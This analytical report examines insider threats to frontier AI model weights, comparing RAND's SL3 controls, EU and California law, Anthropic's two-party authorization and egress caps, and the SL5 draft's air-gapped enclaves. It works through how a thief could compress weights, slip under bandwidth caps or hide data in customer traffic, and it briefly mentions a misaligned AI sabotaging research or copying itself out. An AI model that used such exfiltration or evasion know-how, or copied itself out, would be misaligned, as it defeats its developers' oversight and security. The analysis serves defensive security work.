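Even a low score is worrying if attackers can try repeatedly. If a criminal group had a 10 per cent chance of placing any one applicant and sent ten, it would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time, assuming the chances were independent. The deceptive remote-hiring schemes mentioned earlier use repeated attempts in this way, since the organisers lose little when an applicant is rejected.

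RAND generally added a defence to its benchmarks at the lowest security level where the matching attackers scored above 1. Placement scored 1 at SL3, so defences aimed specifically at placed candidates begin at SL4, although SL3 includes background checks that may catch some of them.

### Few copies and few people who can read them

Under the 2024 benchmark, a company first finds all its copies of the weights and moves them to a few centrally managed locations. It may keep separate copies for training, research and serving customers, but researchers cannot make extra copies for convenience. The machines that hold the weights are not used for less sensitive work or shared with other organisations.

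Keeping the weights in a central store stops an employee from taking a forgotten copy from a poorly protected research server. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting such a copy at an average company. But the people who run the central store can still reach everything in it, so RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, approve each new full copy.

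The company then limits who can get close to the weights:

- up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data comes out
- up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network
- up to 20 may make copies.

Everyone else uses the model through narrower interfaces. Permissions also expire, so an engineer who needed access for one project has to ask again for the next.

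These limits prevent theft by the many employees who would otherwise have access they rarely use, but not by a dishonest person among the 20. If one reader in a thousand would betray the company, as assumed earlier, the chance of a leak from a group of 20 is about 2 per cent.

The limits on how many people may access the weights were among the most disputed parts of the study. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut that number to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Better interfaces can settle part of this dispute, because a researcher who can run the same experiment without reading the weights loses little when the company removes her access.

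### Interfaces that let staff use a model without copying it

RAND's benchmark describes three approaches to putting a copy-resistant interface between staff and the weights, each suited to different kinds of work.

The most restrictive option is a set of commands that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, the program accepts text and returns text. For research that trains the model further, the program can offer one command that runs data forward through the model and another that sends corrections back through it. Neither command returns the weights.

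Checking these commands is harder than looking for one that copies a file. Even a command that returns a single weight by its position could leak the model, because an employee could write a script that calls it a trillion times. RAND also warns against letting researchers choose their own formula for scoring the model's errors, because they could choose formulas whose results reveal the weights.

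Checked commands block direct copying but not distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model to imitate a better model's answers. An employee who maintains the interface could also add a command that leaks weights. SL3 requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and RAND stresses that nobody should be able to skip this step through a "force submit" feature or direct access to the files.

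Some researchers need to run unreviewed code, which a company can allow on a server that limits how much data leaves it. RAND suggests keeping each year's total output below 1 per cent of the size of the weights. It also gives an example in which 50 researchers each receive one gigabyte a month.

Those two suggestions conflict for a one-terabyte model, because one per cent is ten gigabytes a year and a single researcher's quota comes to 12. The quotas still slow down someone acting alone. If a thief rounds 16-bit weights to four bits, he needs 250 gigabytes, which would take one researcher almost 21 years, ten colluding researchers about two years, and all 50 five months. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of their stored size, which would shorten these times to about eight years for one researcher, ten months for ten, and two months for all 50.

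The limit therefore works well against a lone thief but poorly against a large group or an outsider who has taken over many accounts. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

The remaining approach gives engineers complete freedom inside a room with an isolated network. They can print every weight on the screen, but nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. This blocks theft over the internet, so an insider can take only what they can remember, write down or smuggle past the check at the door. RAND expects that check to become harder as electronic devices get smaller and easier to hide.

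All three approaches would disrupt current research. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings satisfies none of them, because it reads the full weights. A company would have to rewrite these tools or move the people who use them into the isolated room. This may be the hardest part of SL3 to finish within a year, because a company cannot do it by buying security software.

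### Encryption while the model runs

Companies routinely encrypt weights in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. While the weights are decrypted, the machine's administrator may be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping them in a protected area inside the chip that the administrator cannot read.

RAND describes how this should work for weights. The protected area generates an encryption key and never releases it. The weights are always encrypted outside this area. The chip runs only code that the company has audited and signed, and this code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answer.

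An administrator who copies the disk or ordinary memory then gets a file he cannot use. But an insider who can get malicious code signed could make the protected area release the weights, so the company still needs people outside his control to review code carefully. In 2024, RAND also found that confidential computing on specialised AI chips did not protect against physical tampering with the hardware.

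RAND was somewhat inconsistent about when companies should adopt confidential computing. When RAND announced the study, it listed confidential computing among the measures that developers should prioritise and could achieve within a year. The benchmark, however, places it at SL4, to be used "when available", and describes it as not yet ready for production. A company could therefore meet the 2024 benchmark for SL3 while leaving its weights unencrypted in memory. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that the technology was worth pursuing, so its place at SL4 reflects its immaturity more than doubt about its value.

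### An insider threat programme

An insider threat programme is meant to identify dishonest or pressured employees before they take anything. Under RAND's benchmark, the company runs background checks on all staff and screens those with access to weights or sensitive systems every six months. It also trains employees to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, and warns them that it monitors their use of the weights and will prosecute tampering.

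This can stop a volunteer who shows signs of his plans or who fears being caught. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure supports training people to report such behaviour, but it also suggests that in most cases nobody noticed any. It covers only convicted thieves, so careful ones are probably underrepresented.

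A coerced employee may also act before the programme detects the coercion. Someone who passes a screening in January and receives a threat in February could copy a file long before the next screening in July. The interfaces and limits on access have to stop that person.

RAND also suggests honeypots, which are decoys that no employee has a reason to open. The security team might leave a fake copy of the weights on a server and get an alert whenever anyone accesses it. This could catch an insider who is exploring the network, as Snowden did when he searched colleagues' drives. But an insider who already works with the real weights has no need to look for a copy. RAND notes beside the recommendation that many of its experts thought honeypots ineffective.

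### Testers with an employee's login

At SL3, a company hires an elite outside team to try to break its defences. RAND wants the team to have substantial funding, the system's design and code, and real employee credentials. The credentials let testers start with an insider's access instead of spending time breaking in.

The company must also have two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. The team tests each layer separately, and a failure in either counts as a failure of the whole system, so a company cannot rely on a strong network to make up for a weak interface.

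A good test can find routes an insider could use that the company has overlooked, such as an old account that can still read the weights, but it can't show whether a particular employee would accept a bribe. RAND leaves tests of employees' integrity until SL4, along with repeated attempts to extract the weights. Test results can also become outdated within weeks if engineers change the interface.

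### What the law requires

RAND's controls are voluntary, and RAND said in 2024 that it did not intend its benchmarks as a compliance regime. European and Californian laws now cover some of the same topics, but with much less detail about insiders.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet this duty. Companies that sign it must define which attackers their security should stop, and must include insiders. Its measures include background checks for people who might gain access to unreleased weights, hardened interfaces and a limit on how many people can bypass them. It also includes confidential computing, which RAND's 2024 benchmark does not include until SL4.

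The code is voluntary, and a signatory can use other measures that achieve the same objectives, but the duty in the Act is binding whether or not a company signs. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that ignored insiders would struggle to argue that its security was adequate, but the Act sets no limit on how many people may read the weights or how much data may leave.

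California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

California therefore enforces the promises a company has made. A developer that commits to two-person approval and then skips it breaks the law, but one that published a vaguer framework may be able to skip it legally. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises general.

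The two systems also have different rules for reporting a theft. Signatories to the EU code must report a serious security breach involving the model, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning about it. SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report that an employee sold a model to a rival.

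Neither system requires a company to adopt RAND's 262 controls or to prove that an insider could not copy the weights. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times investigation.

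### Whether a completed checklist stops a thief

A common criticism of long lists of controls is that a company can satisfy every item and still be easy to steal from. Google's experience with Linwei Ding supports this, since an auditor could have marked every control he got past as satisfied.

A count of controls also doesn't show which ones matter most. A company with 250 of the 262 might lack only minor paperwork, or it might lack the interface that stops staff from copying the weights. RAND's experts could not have settled on a simple weighting, because they agreed more about which measures to include than about which provide most of the protection. RAND warned in 2024 that an overly prescriptive framework can draw a company's attention away from its own weaknesses.

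The list also covers only some of what a dishonest employee could do, because RAND's levels for weights concern theft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which compares widely used security standards with the threats to AI data centres, includes sabotage and the poisoning of training data among those threats. Some of the controls against theft would also make it harder for an insider to secretly alter a model.

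But companies that set their own goals can be even harder to judge. RAND argued that without a shared benchmark, security teams can reach very different conclusions about what robust protection requires. A list of controls at least lets an outsider ask why one is missing. It also helps with careless employees, since much of the risk they pose comes from ordinary mistakes such as an open storage setting or an extra copy.

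Informed observers disagree about where frontier developers fall on RAND's scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated them as broadly equivalent to SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, told the Financial Times that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders.

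Rosen's assessment came more than two years after RAND said that companies could put its priority measures in place within a year. If she is right, the timetable may still have been realistic, because companies may have chosen to spend their engineers' time on new models. But the delay would suggest that even a feasible schedule has little effect when nobody outside the company can require it to comply.

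The outside tests in SL3 are the best answer to the criticism of checklists, provided that companies report the results and not just that a test took place. A regulator or customer could ask how much data a team with a researcher's login removed and how long the company took to notice. A bad result would be strong evidence that the controls do not work, however many are in place. Because unskilled or restricted testers could also produce a good result, anyone relying on one needs to know who chose the testers and what the company put off limits.

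## Anthropic: two-party authorization and limits on outgoing data

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had implemented two of the controls RAND recommends: a second person's approval for access to weights, and a limit on outgoing data. Both are part of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and covers fewer insiders than RAND's similarly named SL3.

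Anthropic defined the ASL-3 standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the 2025 version, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards once it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, so it adopted the safeguards as a precaution. Some filter dangerous questions and answers, and others protect the weights.

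### Asking for access to the weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the most important of more than 100 new security controls. To reach the weights, an employee has to identify herself with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person then has to approve the request in real time. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Anthropic planned in October 2024 to end standing access to the weights, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Suppose 40 engineers each need the weights for two hours a week. Standing access would let a thief use any of the 40 accounts at any hour, whereas with expiring permissions, fewer than one account on average has access at a given moment. The security team then has much less to watch, and a stolen password usually will not give access to the weights.

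A second person's approval is a weaker protection against the employee herself. As at a nuclear site, the control can fail if the two collude or if the approver grants requests out of habit. The approver also judges the stated reason for access, but an engineer with a real fault to repair could copy files during the same session.

An insider might instead change the software that grants access. Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes to the code that handles weights and security, a cryptographic signature on every change to that code, and a named team in charge of its critical parts. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but it means that deciding which files are less sensitive is also a security decision. Anthropic also allows only approved programs to run on company computers, which stops an employee from installing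 a copying tool but not from misusing an approved program.

Anthropic's non-binding 2024 plans also included fake model weights as decoys and regular sweeps for listening devices. OpenAI staff found such a device in a conference room two years later. When Anthropic adopted the safeguards, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. It had expected to need 5 to 10 per cent.

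### How long a cap makes a thief wait

Most of these controls follow practice at other security-conscious organisations. Anthropic described the limit on outgoing data, which it calls an egress bandwidth control, as more experimental. The weights are large, so limiting the transfer rate is meant to give the company time to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

The time needed to copy a model is

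T = 8S / (rB)

where S is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the outgoing rate in bits per second, and r is the compression ratio, or how many times smaller the thief makes the file before sending it. The 8 converts bytes to bits. For a two-terabyte model, 8S is 16 trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, an uncompressed copy takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second it takes 18.5 days, but a thief who makes the file 16 times smaller needs only 28 hours.

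| Outgoing rate | Uncompressed | 4 times smaller | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days | 44 hours |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, claimed that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, cutting copying times from months to days. They measured the 16-fold figure on a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, so it may not hold for a frontier model, although they found signs that larger models compress better. They proposed three defences: making weights harder to compress, making them harder to find, and hiding a watermark in them. They favoured the watermark because it is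 cheap and effective, but it only helps the owner trace a copy after the theft.

### Choosing the cap

A defender can use the formula to calculate a limit on B. Let D be the time from the start of the copying until the company blocks it. The copying has to take longer than D, so B has to be less than 8S/(rD).

Suppose the security team would notice the copying within two days and need one more day to find the source and cut it off. For a two-terabyte model compressed 16-fold, the cap has to be below about 3.9 megabits per second. A team that ignored compression would set the cap at about 62 megabits per second, which would let a thief finish in less than five hours.

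D depends mostly on how long the company takes to notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that an outside tip revealed in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, so this may be the contractor breach mentioned earlier. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

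If Anthropic had based its cap on only the 90 minutes, the same formula would allow 185 megabits per second. With three weeks as D, it would allow about half a megabit per second, less than a 300th as much. The contractors did not take any weights, and Anthropic probably watches its weight servers more closely than it watched those accounts, so three weeks may be too pessimistic. But a fast response doesn't justify a higher cap if nobody knows how long a theft could go unnoticed.

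The chance of detection also depends on how long the copying takes. If monitoring has a 5 per cent chance of detecting the copying on any given day, it will catch about 61 per cent of thefts that take 18.5 days, but only about 6 per cent of those that take 28 hours. Compression therefore helps a thief even when the defender has no fixed deadline. A cap without monitoring only delays the theft, since a patient insider can send data just below the limit until the copy is complete.

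Expiring permissions make a cap more effective. An insider who gets four hours of access at 10 megabits per second can send out 18 gigabytes. Even after 16-fold compression, the model in this example is 125 gigabytes, so he needs seven permissions, each with a reason and a second person's approval. Without compression he would need more than a hundred. But if he can first copy the weights to another machine inside the company, he no longer needs new permissions, and only the cap limits him. If he can plug in a storage device, he doesn't need the network, so the cap doesn't apply either.

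### Why customers make a low cap hard to keep

A company that sells access to its model has to send data out constantly, because every answer leaves its servers. If 100,000 customers are receiving answers at the same time, each at 50 tokens per second, and a token takes up about four bytes, the text alone comes to 160 megabits per second. At that rate, a two-terabyte model could be sent out in 28 hours, or in under two hours if it were compressed to one-sixteenth of its size.

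A total cap below 160 megabits per second would make customers wait. The company has to leave room for busy hours and for growth. Images also need much more outgoing data than text, since a one-megabyte image uses as much as 250,000 tokens.

A thief cannot easily use all of this traffic, because customers would notice if their answers stopped arriving. If he can hide stolen data in 1 per cent of it, he can send 1.6 megabits per second and would need about a week to send the compressed model. The company then has to find the stolen data among a much larger amount of legitimate traffic.

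Capping each machine separately helps more than capping the whole service. If 1,000 servers share the work equally, each sends out only 160 kilobits per second. A thief who controls one of them would need 72 days to send the compressed model. But he could use the whole service's traffic if he controlled all the servers or could change their limits, as some administrators can. The SL5 draft standard puts caps in hardware, which is harder to change than a software setting.

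Companies also have legitimate reasons to move an entire model, for example to a new data centre. At 10 megabits per second, that would take 18.5 days, so they need a faster route for approved copies. An insider who can use that route can avoid the cap. In May 2025, Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its security controls, but it did not say how many concerned outgoing data.

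Anthropic called its first caps preliminary. It expected limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected copying very difficult, which suggests that they were not low enough yet. It did not publish the cap, which is reasonable because a thief could use the number to plan. However, outsiders therefore cannot check whether the cap would leave enough time to detect a theft. Anthropic also said that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that the caps were a step towards this.

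The work also made Anthropic find out how data was leaving its systems, since it had to know this before it could set a limit. A company can easily be wrong about this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during security tests. A mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment had left the models able to reach the internet. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress pointed out that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. None of this involved stolen weights, but Anthropic had gone months without noticing an open route to the internet, and a cap on outgoing data protects only the routes it covers.

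### The insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out

The ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect weights against "most attackers", including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. On 14 May 2025, the same month it announced the new safeguards, Anthropic changed a footnote about which employees the standard covered. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

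In the footnote, "sophisticated" describes a person's access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. Everyone else is a basic insider. A talented hacker in the sales department would therefore be a basic insider, while a new engineer who can request two hours on a weight server would be a sophisticated one. The standard would not cover an administrator in Edward Snowden's position, no matter how little skill his theft required.

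This exclusion covers the people who use two-party authorization, because anyone who can request temporary access to the weights is sophisticated by definition. The standard therefore did not require Anthropic to be well protected against them. Two-party authorization may still stop some of them, and it helps against an outsider with a stolen account. But when Anthropic said it met the ASL-3 standard, it did not claim that a dishonest engineer with access would fail to steal the weights.

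RAND's SL3 does cover such employees when they act with modest resources, so a company could meet ASL-3 but fall short of SL3 on this point.

Anthropic justified the change separately for each of the two dangers that called for the standard. The first was that a model might help people make weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without filters. This is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of writing requests that reliably gets past the filters, than through theft. The relatively few employees who could steal a model would not, in Anthropic's view, change the risk significantly. The second danger was a model that could do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. The company argued that the main threat in this case is the model sabotaging work from inside, which does not require anyone to steal it.

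The argument about weapons is reasonable if an employee sells the model to a single rival that keeps it private, but much weaker if the employee posts the files online, because one thief can then give an unfiltered model to everyone with enough computing power. Having few possible thieves makes a theft less likely but no less harmful. Anthropic aims to respond to a new jailbreak within days or weeks, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

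The argument about research also leaves out theft, which would add to the danger even if the AI never sabotaged anything. A rival that stole a model able to replace junior researchers could run many copies of it.

Critics also objected to how many people the definition might cover. Anthropic's models run partly on other companies' machines, and one reading of "systems that process model weights" includes data-centre staff and executives at those companies, perhaps thousands of people. The reply was that almost none of them have authorised access to the weights. That may be true, but the definition refers to access to the systems, which is broader. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", so it is unclear whether a partner's technician counts as an insider. Anthropic does require partners to have equivalent protections, including some against their own insiders.

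Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Whether that is fair depends mainly on how many employees can request access, which the policy does not specify. If only a dozen can, the standard still covers nearly all staff, though not the people best placed to steal the weights. If most researchers can, it excludes a large part of the company. Anthropic also narrowed the standard in the month it had to meet it, so it looks as if the company could not have met the old one. Anthropic has not said whether that was the case.

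### What the policy requires now

Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that it met the standard, it had to restrict the use of the model and further training, and in an extreme case delete the weights. The company replaced this approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections. The policy refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls" without naming two-party authorization or the cap on outgoing data. Anthropic may change the details as long as the replacements are at least as robust, and it has to publish updates. This allows it to adopt better controls, but Anthropic itself judges whether a replacement is as robust.

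The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and its strongest language about insiders is in the recommendations.

| Version | Which insiders it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 May 2025 | Employees, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Condition for using models that need ASL-3 |
| From 14 May 2025 | Only employees who neither have access to systems that process weights nor can request it | Condition for using models that need ASL-3 |
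| July 2026, company plan | No list of who is covered; AI checks activity logs for "concerning behavior by insiders" | Anthropic's own plan for when AI can automate research |
| July 2026, industry recommendation | Even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive | Anthropic does not commit to meeting it alone |

The 2025 exclusion now appears only in the policy's record of past changes. Anthropic has not replaced it with a promise to stop the people it excluded, and the protections it promises to maintain were built to a standard that did not cover those people. Little seems to have changed in practice, since the company admitted a month after this version took effect that it was not secure enough against sophisticated insiders.

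Anthropic's plan to check logs could still help. The company wants to collect records of all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to look for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff and by AI systems. Such checks might have caught a pattern like Linwei Ding's uploads, which sat in Google's logs for months. But Anthropic ties the plan to a threshold for AI that can automate the work of large research teams.

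Beyond preventing theft, Anthropic recommends that the industry ensure no insider can cause a catastrophe by using a company's less restricted internal tools or secretly modifying a model. For AI that can automate research, it also recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to all this alone because a careful developer that paused might fall behind less careful ones. That is a serious argument about pausing development, but a less convincing reason to delay insider controls. A company can strengthen those controls without stopping its research, though they take engineers' time and slow some of the work.

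### What Anthropic's reports claim

The current policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. When a report describes a protection already in place, the company must either maintain it as described or track and report noteworthy changes. The first report, from February 2026, covers the security of model weights in an appendix of about two pages.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the second report, gives the report's length as 186 pages. Anthropic rated all four dangers it assessed "low" or below, but it raised its ratings for two. One was the danger of known chemical and biological weapons, where the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters. According to The Next Web, the filters had been off for contractors' chats.

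The gap in the filters shows that Anthropic can believe a safeguard is working when part of it is switched off. It does not show that two-party authorization or the cap has failed, because the filters are separate from the controls on weights. The disclosure counts in favour of the reporting requirement, since readers learned that the earlier rating had been too low. But Anthropic made the correction only after it found the gap.

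The policy requires a full external review of these reports only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, asks for one. Before any such review, the company could publish a more useful security result without revealing its cap on outgoing data. It could give testers an engineer's access, let them try to copy out a harmless file the size of a model, and report how much they removed before anyone stopped them.

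## The SL5 draft standard: an isolated network with an inner zone for weights

Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary design for such a network. It puts the weights in an inner zone that runs only approved programs. This zone connects to the rest of the network through a link too slow to carry the model out in any useful time.

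### Who wrote it, and which attacker it assumes

Members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the draft standard. The Institute for Security and Technology incubated the group to protect weights, algorithms and architectures from the most capable states, according to the institute's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole text.

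The standard is still at version 0.1. Thiergart and colleagues updated the web edition on 4 June 2026, when it had 43 controls. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* in that edition describes the same zones as the March text. Like RAND's SL3 controls, the standard builds on NIST's catalogue, but it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so a company would need many other controls to reach SL5.

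The draft standard assumes the strongest attacker on RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could recruit or place several employees at once, so the design cannot depend on any one person's honesty. The draft also counts a misaligned AI system, which might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network, as a distinct kind of insider, but does not yet include controls specific to that threat.

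Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. They expect such a company to benefit increasingly from its models' research and relatively less from selling access to them. An air gap is then practical because the network does not have to send answers to customers. But a company that also sells the model needs another copy outside the network, and a thief would target that copy. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said that nobody can reliably connect an AI system to the internet and know that its weights are safe from extraction. SL5 therefore protects a model only while the company keeps it for internal use.

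### The zones, from the outside in

A Black Zone is an area with no network path to protected information. It can be in the same building as the weights. For example, it might be the building's reception area.

A Red Zone is a hardened space where protected information may be present. It is built to the rules for SCIFs. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following a colleague in. Wireless devices and video-call equipment are forbidden, and so are windows unless a safety code requires them.

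Attackers may be able to reconstruct data from the faint radio signals that computers give off, so Red Zones also need protection against this eavesdropping. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data-centre standards rarely recommend enough such protection outside classified settings. The SL5 draft requires shielding around each Red Zone, and further shielded enclosures for the computers that process the most sensitive models. These enclosures must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

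The SL5 Network lies entirely inside Red Zones and has no connection to outside networks. It can link several sites, for example a data centre and an office in San Francisco. All traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product should not expose the data.

The Weight Enclaves are the innermost parts of this network. They hold the "covered models" (those the company has decided need SL5 protection) and every system that needs direct access to their weights.

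| Zone | Who may enter or use it | What software may run | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Zone | No special SL5 clearance needed | No SL5 restriction | No SL5 limit, since it has no path to protected information |
| Red Zone | Staff at the highest of the Task Force's five sensitivity levels, with at least two present; everyone else needs a constant escort | Depends on the network zone inside it | No radio signals; all equipment uses cables |
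| SL5 Network | People working inside a Red Zone | Approved software, plus unreviewed code in confined machines | Nothing over outside networks; encrypted traffic to other Red Zones |
| Weight Enclave | As for the Red Zone; two people must authorise operations on weights | Only tested and signed code | Small outputs over a hardware-limited link; larger transfers on encrypted drives |

The entry rule may be hard to apply in an office. Every terminal on the SL5 Network has to be in a Red Zone, where only staff at the highest sensitivity level are allowed without an escort. The Task Force intends that level for custodians of the weights. If 20 of an office's 200 researchers were custodians, each would have to escort nine colleagues all day. The company could instead clear all 200 to the highest level, but this would be slow and expensive, and most of them would never need to handle the weights.

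Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that SL5 would not require a whole organisation to work in a SCIF, because most work at AI companies does not need direct read access to the full weights. The later draft is stricter. It keeps most staff away from the weights, but still requires anyone who uses the SL5 Network to work in a room built to SCIF rules.

### One experiment beside the weights

A researcher might want to know whether a covered model's internal computations contain signs that its own answer is false. Her program must run inside a Weight Enclave because it has to read the numbers the model computes while answering.

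She writes the program at a terminal in a Red Zone and tries it on a less capable model outside the enclave. Other staff then test it for faults and for ways it could leak the weights. If they approve it, the company adds a cryptographic signature, which stops matching if anyone alters the program. The chips in the enclave run only code with a matching signature.

The program asks the model 10,000 questions, each involving 1,000 tokens. If the model has 100 layers and each layer computes 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the experiment produces 20 terabytes of raw data, ten times the size of a two-terabyte model. The program therefore analyses the data inside the enclave and reduces it to one four-byte score per layer for each question, or four megabytes in total.

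Only those scores cross the link to the researcher's terminal. She never types commands inside the enclave or sees the weights. If she finds a mistake, she has to correct the program outside and submit it for testing again.

A dishonest researcher would have to get a leaking program past the testers, and the link would still limit how much the program could send. This is better than a single approval as long as different people control the two defences, because someone who could both sign programs and alter the link could defeat both.

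### How slow the link has to be

Anthropic wanted its cap to give staff time to notice a theft. Thiergart and colleagues want the theft to take too long even if nobody notices, which requires a much lower cap, and they want hardware to enforce it. Their cap covers all outgoing traffic together, so a thief who hides weights in ordinary results gains no extra capacity.

The draft gives no figure for the cap. If a company wants the theft of a two-terabyte model to take at least two years, and assumes that a thief can shrink the file to a sixteenth of its size, the copying-time formula given earlier puts the cap at about 16 kilobits per second. At that rate, the researcher's scores would take 33 minutes to cross the link, and her 20 terabytes of raw data would take more than 300 years.

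The design relies on outputs being much smaller than weights. Test scores and short answers are, but all of the enclave's users share the cap. At four bytes per token, 16 kilobits per second is enough for 500 tokens per second, or about ten people receiving answers at once at the speed assumed in the previous section.

Automated research, the main use the authors have in mind, could need far more bandwidth. If 10,000 copies of a model each wrote 50 tokens per second, they would produce 16 megabits per second, a thousand times the cap. A link fast enough for all that text could also carry the compressed model out in about 17 hours.

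The authors suggest several ways to reduce the traffic. Systems that exchange a lot of data can all sit inside the enclave, so that only their final results leave. The enclave can also discard the model's reasoning and send out only its conclusions. If reasoning makes up 99 per cent of the text in this example, the remainder still needs 160 kilobits per second, ten times the cap. The covered model could instead send out a short plan for each experiment and leave the details to less capable models outside, though those models might do the work less well.

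The assumption also fails for small models. A 20-gigabyte model would need a cap of 160 bits per second under the same conditions, or five tokens per second shared among all users. If developers learn to fit dangerous abilities into much smaller models, a cap strict enough to protect those models would make them almost unusable.

The draft calls for alternative controls where outputs are too large for the cap, but does not name any. Raising the cap to 160 kilobits per second would let a thief copy the two-terabyte model in about ten weeks, so the company would again have to notice the theft in time. Even a low cap does little to protect ideas, which take up far less data than weights.

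### Where unreviewed code may run

Researchers and AI systems need to try ideas that may not work, and the draft lets them do so outside the Weight Enclaves, on physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. For example, a covered model could propose a new training method, write a program to test it on a small model, and send the program out of the enclave. The program could then run on one of these machines without passing the full human review.

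The confinement limits what faulty or malicious code can reach. The machine holds no covered weights, so code that escapes it would still have to get into an enclave to steal them. But it might reach research code and unpublished techniques on the wider SL5 Network, which a state could value as much as the model.

This division limits the slowest checks to the work that needs them. If 95 of 100 experiments use only small models, those can start immediately and the other five have to wait for testing and signing. The benefit is smaller for a team that studies the internal workings of the largest model, because most of the team's experiments may need that model's weights.

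### Chips that keep out their own servers

An AI accelerator, the specialised chip that runs a model, normally sits in a server controlled by an ordinary processor called the host. The SL5 draft requires the confidential computing described earlier, but the accelerator, not the host, must control who can read the accelerator's memory.

The chip blocks the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and restores it only after encrypting whatever the host will receive. Connections between accelerators also carry encrypted data, so tapping a cable would reveal nothing useful. Each chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to prove its identity and show that it started with authorised software.

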